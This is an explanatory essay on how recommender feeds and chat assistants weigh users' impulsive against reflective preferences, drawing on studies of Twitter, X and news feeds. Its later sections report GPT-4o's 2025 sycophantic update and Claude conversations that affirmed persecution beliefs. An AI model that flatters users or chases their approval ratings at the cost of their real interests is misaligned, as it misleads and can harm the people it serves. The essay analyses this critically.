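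While the reflective part is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. The time could have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective part stays interested with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. A session therefore has two stages. In the first, the user gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, the user loses W per item until something fails to appeal to the impulsive part, which takes an average of p/(1 − p) items. This gives

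average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Value to the reflective part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement down the table until the user suddenly quit. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 91 per cent, but a visit is then worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues think this helps explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

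Longer sessions can also mean that users get more value. When p is 0 and q is 0.8, the average session is five items long and has a value of 10. Raising q to 0.9 doubles both the length and the value. Raising p to 5/6 instead halves the value to 5, but the platform sees the same increase in length.

### Crisps and salad

In this model, moreish content isn't always bad for people, because content that appeals to the impulsive part may also be worth more to the reflective part. Suppose v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1, with the other numbers unchanged. The value of a visit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is around 55 per cent and the user views about six items. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 94 per cent and the user views almost 20. Removing everything moreish would therefore make this user slightly worse off, but maximising session length would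 reduce the value of their visit to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that produces the longest sessions isn't the best for the user, there are two possible reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length is close to the best policy.

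A platform could survey people after their sessions to find out which kind of content it has. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. Minimising the difference would be a poor goal, though, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time on it. Reminders to take a break, like the limits some people set on their own phones, should help most where the content is very moreish.

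The model is a version of the endorsement view because it assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. The harm depends on that assumption. In the table, each item in the second stage lowers the reflective part's utility by 1. If the impulsive part got enjoyment worth 1 from each of those items, and that enjoyment counted in full, the extra scrolling would leave the user no worse off overall.

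In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, only the reflective part of a user decides whether to visit. This gives the platform a useful warning sign that doesn't require a survey: the number of visitors falls while sessions get longer. Avoiding a restaurant reveals a temptation in much the same way in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can predict how much a visit will be worth to them and that using the platform doesn't change their tastes, so their model fits a feed that is hard to stop scrolling better than it fits nicotine addiction.

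### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how far Twitter's feed departed from what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person and covered the page so that nobody saw them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

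People choose whom to follow, so the newest-first timeline already reflects some of their deliberate choices. Any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
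| Anger expressed by the author (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. When asked, however, people barely preferred it overall, and they preferred the newest-first timeline for political tweets. The audit doesn't support the stronger claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike. Time spent and stated preferences conflicted mainly over politics, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' point that whether such signals conflict depends on the content.

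Milli and colleagues also simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, but almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Someone who wants both to avoid hostile posts and to understand their opponents would have got only part of what they wanted.

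That simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A larger pool might have included polite posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study covered only a single moment, so it couldn't show how people would respond to the new timeline over several months.

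The survey question has its own weaknesses. Economists often distrust stated preferences because people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and they can say they dislike angry politics without giving anything up. People also rated about 20 tweets in a row, which left little time for the calm reflection Watson had in mind.

### Likes, reposts and replies

Engagement also consists of more than one signal. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, and compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in their feed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and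 −1 that one reversed the other.

Posts from accounts that people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with those people's stated values, while the values that the ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. To explain this, the researchers examined what people did with the posts they saw.

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
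| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, yet X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they object to, the ranking counts these replies as interest, and people then see more such posts.

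This explanation is plausible but not established. The study didn't change anyone's feed, and the figures for individual engagement come from 961 actions by 149 people. In a second study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans, though it stayed negative for Democrats. Replying to a post that expresses values the person rejects also isn't necessarily a lapse, because someone who thinks it important to correct falsehoods may fully endorse the time they spend doing so.

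This is a practical problem for the view that people's choices should determine the utility function. A designer who wants to follow people's behaviour still has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, because the behaviour doesn't determine that number.

### Feeds built from what people ask for

More recent experiments ask people what they want and build a feed from the answers. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed some participants about their feed and had others specify what they wanted by hand in a structured form. Participants then compared the resulting feed with a baseline.

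| How the researchers asked | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

After the interview, people clearly preferred the new feed, but the result for the form could easily have been chance. So if a platform's settings page doesn't make users happier, the platform may have asked them badly, and it shouldn't conclude that they have no wishes beyond their clicks. But almost three in ten people preferred the baseline even after an interview, so stated wishes are not a reliable guide for everyone.

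*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds. These feeds were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were, so participants must have tended to move the most engaging stories down. Their feeds contained about as much news from across the political divide as the engagement-maximising feed did, and they said they wanted a range of views.

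That differs from Milli and colleagues' simulation, in which using stated preferences removed many of the other side's tweets. This may be because people arranging a whole feed think about its balance, whereas people rating one tweet at a time respond only to that tweet. If so, the same person could endorse a varied feed and reject many of the posts that would make it varied. The difference may also come from the samples, since 30 per cent of those interviewed in the news study were political independents.

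*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested whether people could see a difference when a feed followed their values. It took posts from 141 people's feeds and re-ranked them by one of each person's four most important values. Participants saw the result next to Twitter's own ranking and said which contained more of that value. The method needs this check, but people can recognise their values in a feed without wanting to read it.

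*Compass* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use with a field study in which people could say what they wanted to see more of or avoid in a video feed, and attach examples. The study measured the share of watched videos that matched these requests and the share of viewing time spent on those videos. The distinction is useful because someone who asks for documentaries but swipes past them after a few seconds would score higher on the first measure than on the second.

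A platform can also change its ranking without asking each person what they want. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a newest-first feed and a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower and showed people fewer toxic posts, and they continued to enjoy the platform. The researchers chose which posts were worth promoting, and users' enjoyment provided some check on that choice.

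These studies give good evidence that changing the signal changes what people see, but much weaker evidence about which signal reveals what a person really wants, because a feed built on one signal will usually do well when judged by that signal. The tweets in Milli and colleagues' simulated timeline scored highest on stated preference because the researchers selected them by stated preference. If they had judged the timelines by time spent, Twitter's ranking might well have scored highest.

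### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chat assistants show that asking people for their opinion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

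Developers train assistants with reward signals, which are scores that make different kinds of answers more or less likely. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

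A useful signal can lead training to serve one desire over another. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the frank answer. Once users' ratings have more than 3/8 of the weight, training favours the flattering one, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good.

OpenAI's early assessment was that, besides the ratings, changes to memory and more recent training data may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. The public therefore can't tell how flattering the model would have been if OpenAI had left out only the ratings.

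*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers did find the model slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which different groups try different versions. Those tests had a similar weakness to the new reward signal, since both relied on how people responded at the time.

This conflict was more like the smoker's, between what someone wants at ten at night and what they want at breakfast. It wasn't between what people did and what they said, because a thumbs-up, unlike a click, is an explicit judgement. Someone who is furious with a colleague may sincerely approve of an answer that takes their side, then regret the email they sent because of it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give heavy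 weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help prevent regrets like the one over the email, but it would help less with someone like Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her diet, because she would still be satisfied later.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, searching for signs that a conversation could disempower someone by weakening their hold on their own beliefs, values or decisions. In some conversations, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

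Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. It was considerably more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and became more common over time. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Training an assistant to raise those ratings might therefore make such conversations more frequent.

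The ratings don't prove that these users were wrong. "Potential" refers to what a conversation could do, and some people who ask for a complete message to a partner may be bad at writing and glad of the help. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. To show that approval and later judgement conflict, researchers would need to ask the same people again after they had acted on the advice, and even then they would have to decide which answer deserved more weight. Sharma and colleagues say only that the pattern "possibly" suggests a tension between short-term preferences and long-term empowerment.

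### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers also write down how they want an assistant to treat its users, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant not to agree with everything and let it push back politely if a request went against the user's best interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version, states the aim of making models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user wants an assistant to confirm a suspicion.

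Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, lists a larger revision on 29 October 2026 that reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

If a person's intent is just what they ask for, faithfulness to intent is close to the view that choices decide. If it includes what they hope to achieve, faithfulness is closer to Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who asks for box A but wants the diamond in box B. Care for the user adds something like an ideal adviser's concern for a person's good. The permission to push back combines these fairly modestly, since the assistant can object but the user still decides.

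Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists, "in no particular order", at least 14 values that Claude has to weigh, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. They include "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing". This most resembles Armstrong's view that every desire counts, because neither wellbeing nor autonomy automatically cancels the other. But Anthropic selected these values, and they needn't match the desires of the person in the conversation. Lawfare also criticises the lack of guidance on how to weigh them.

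If a smoker asked at ten at night which shops were still open, autonomy would favour telling them, and wellbeing might favour mentioning the nicotine patches they had bought that morning. An assistant could do both. If the smoker had asked it at breakfast to refuse such requests, it couldn't follow both instructions, and neither set of values specifies which to follow.

Neither company tries to find the valuation system in the brain that holds a person's real values. Both documents partly resemble Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to give AI systems the norms of a social role, since they publicly describe how a good assistant behaves. OpenAI argues that it should publish its rules partly because people need to understand why an AI treats them as it does and be able to question it. Users can criticise these norms, but the companies write them, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the norms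 to be negotiated.

A written rule also has limited effect if training rewards something else. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but accepts that Claude's answers may not always live up to it. OpenAI told its assistant not to be a sycophant two months before it released the GPT-4o update. According to Releasebot, eighteen months after withdrawing that update, on the day it published the five values, OpenAI changed the version of GPT-6 that people use without paying for a full subscription to make it less flattering.
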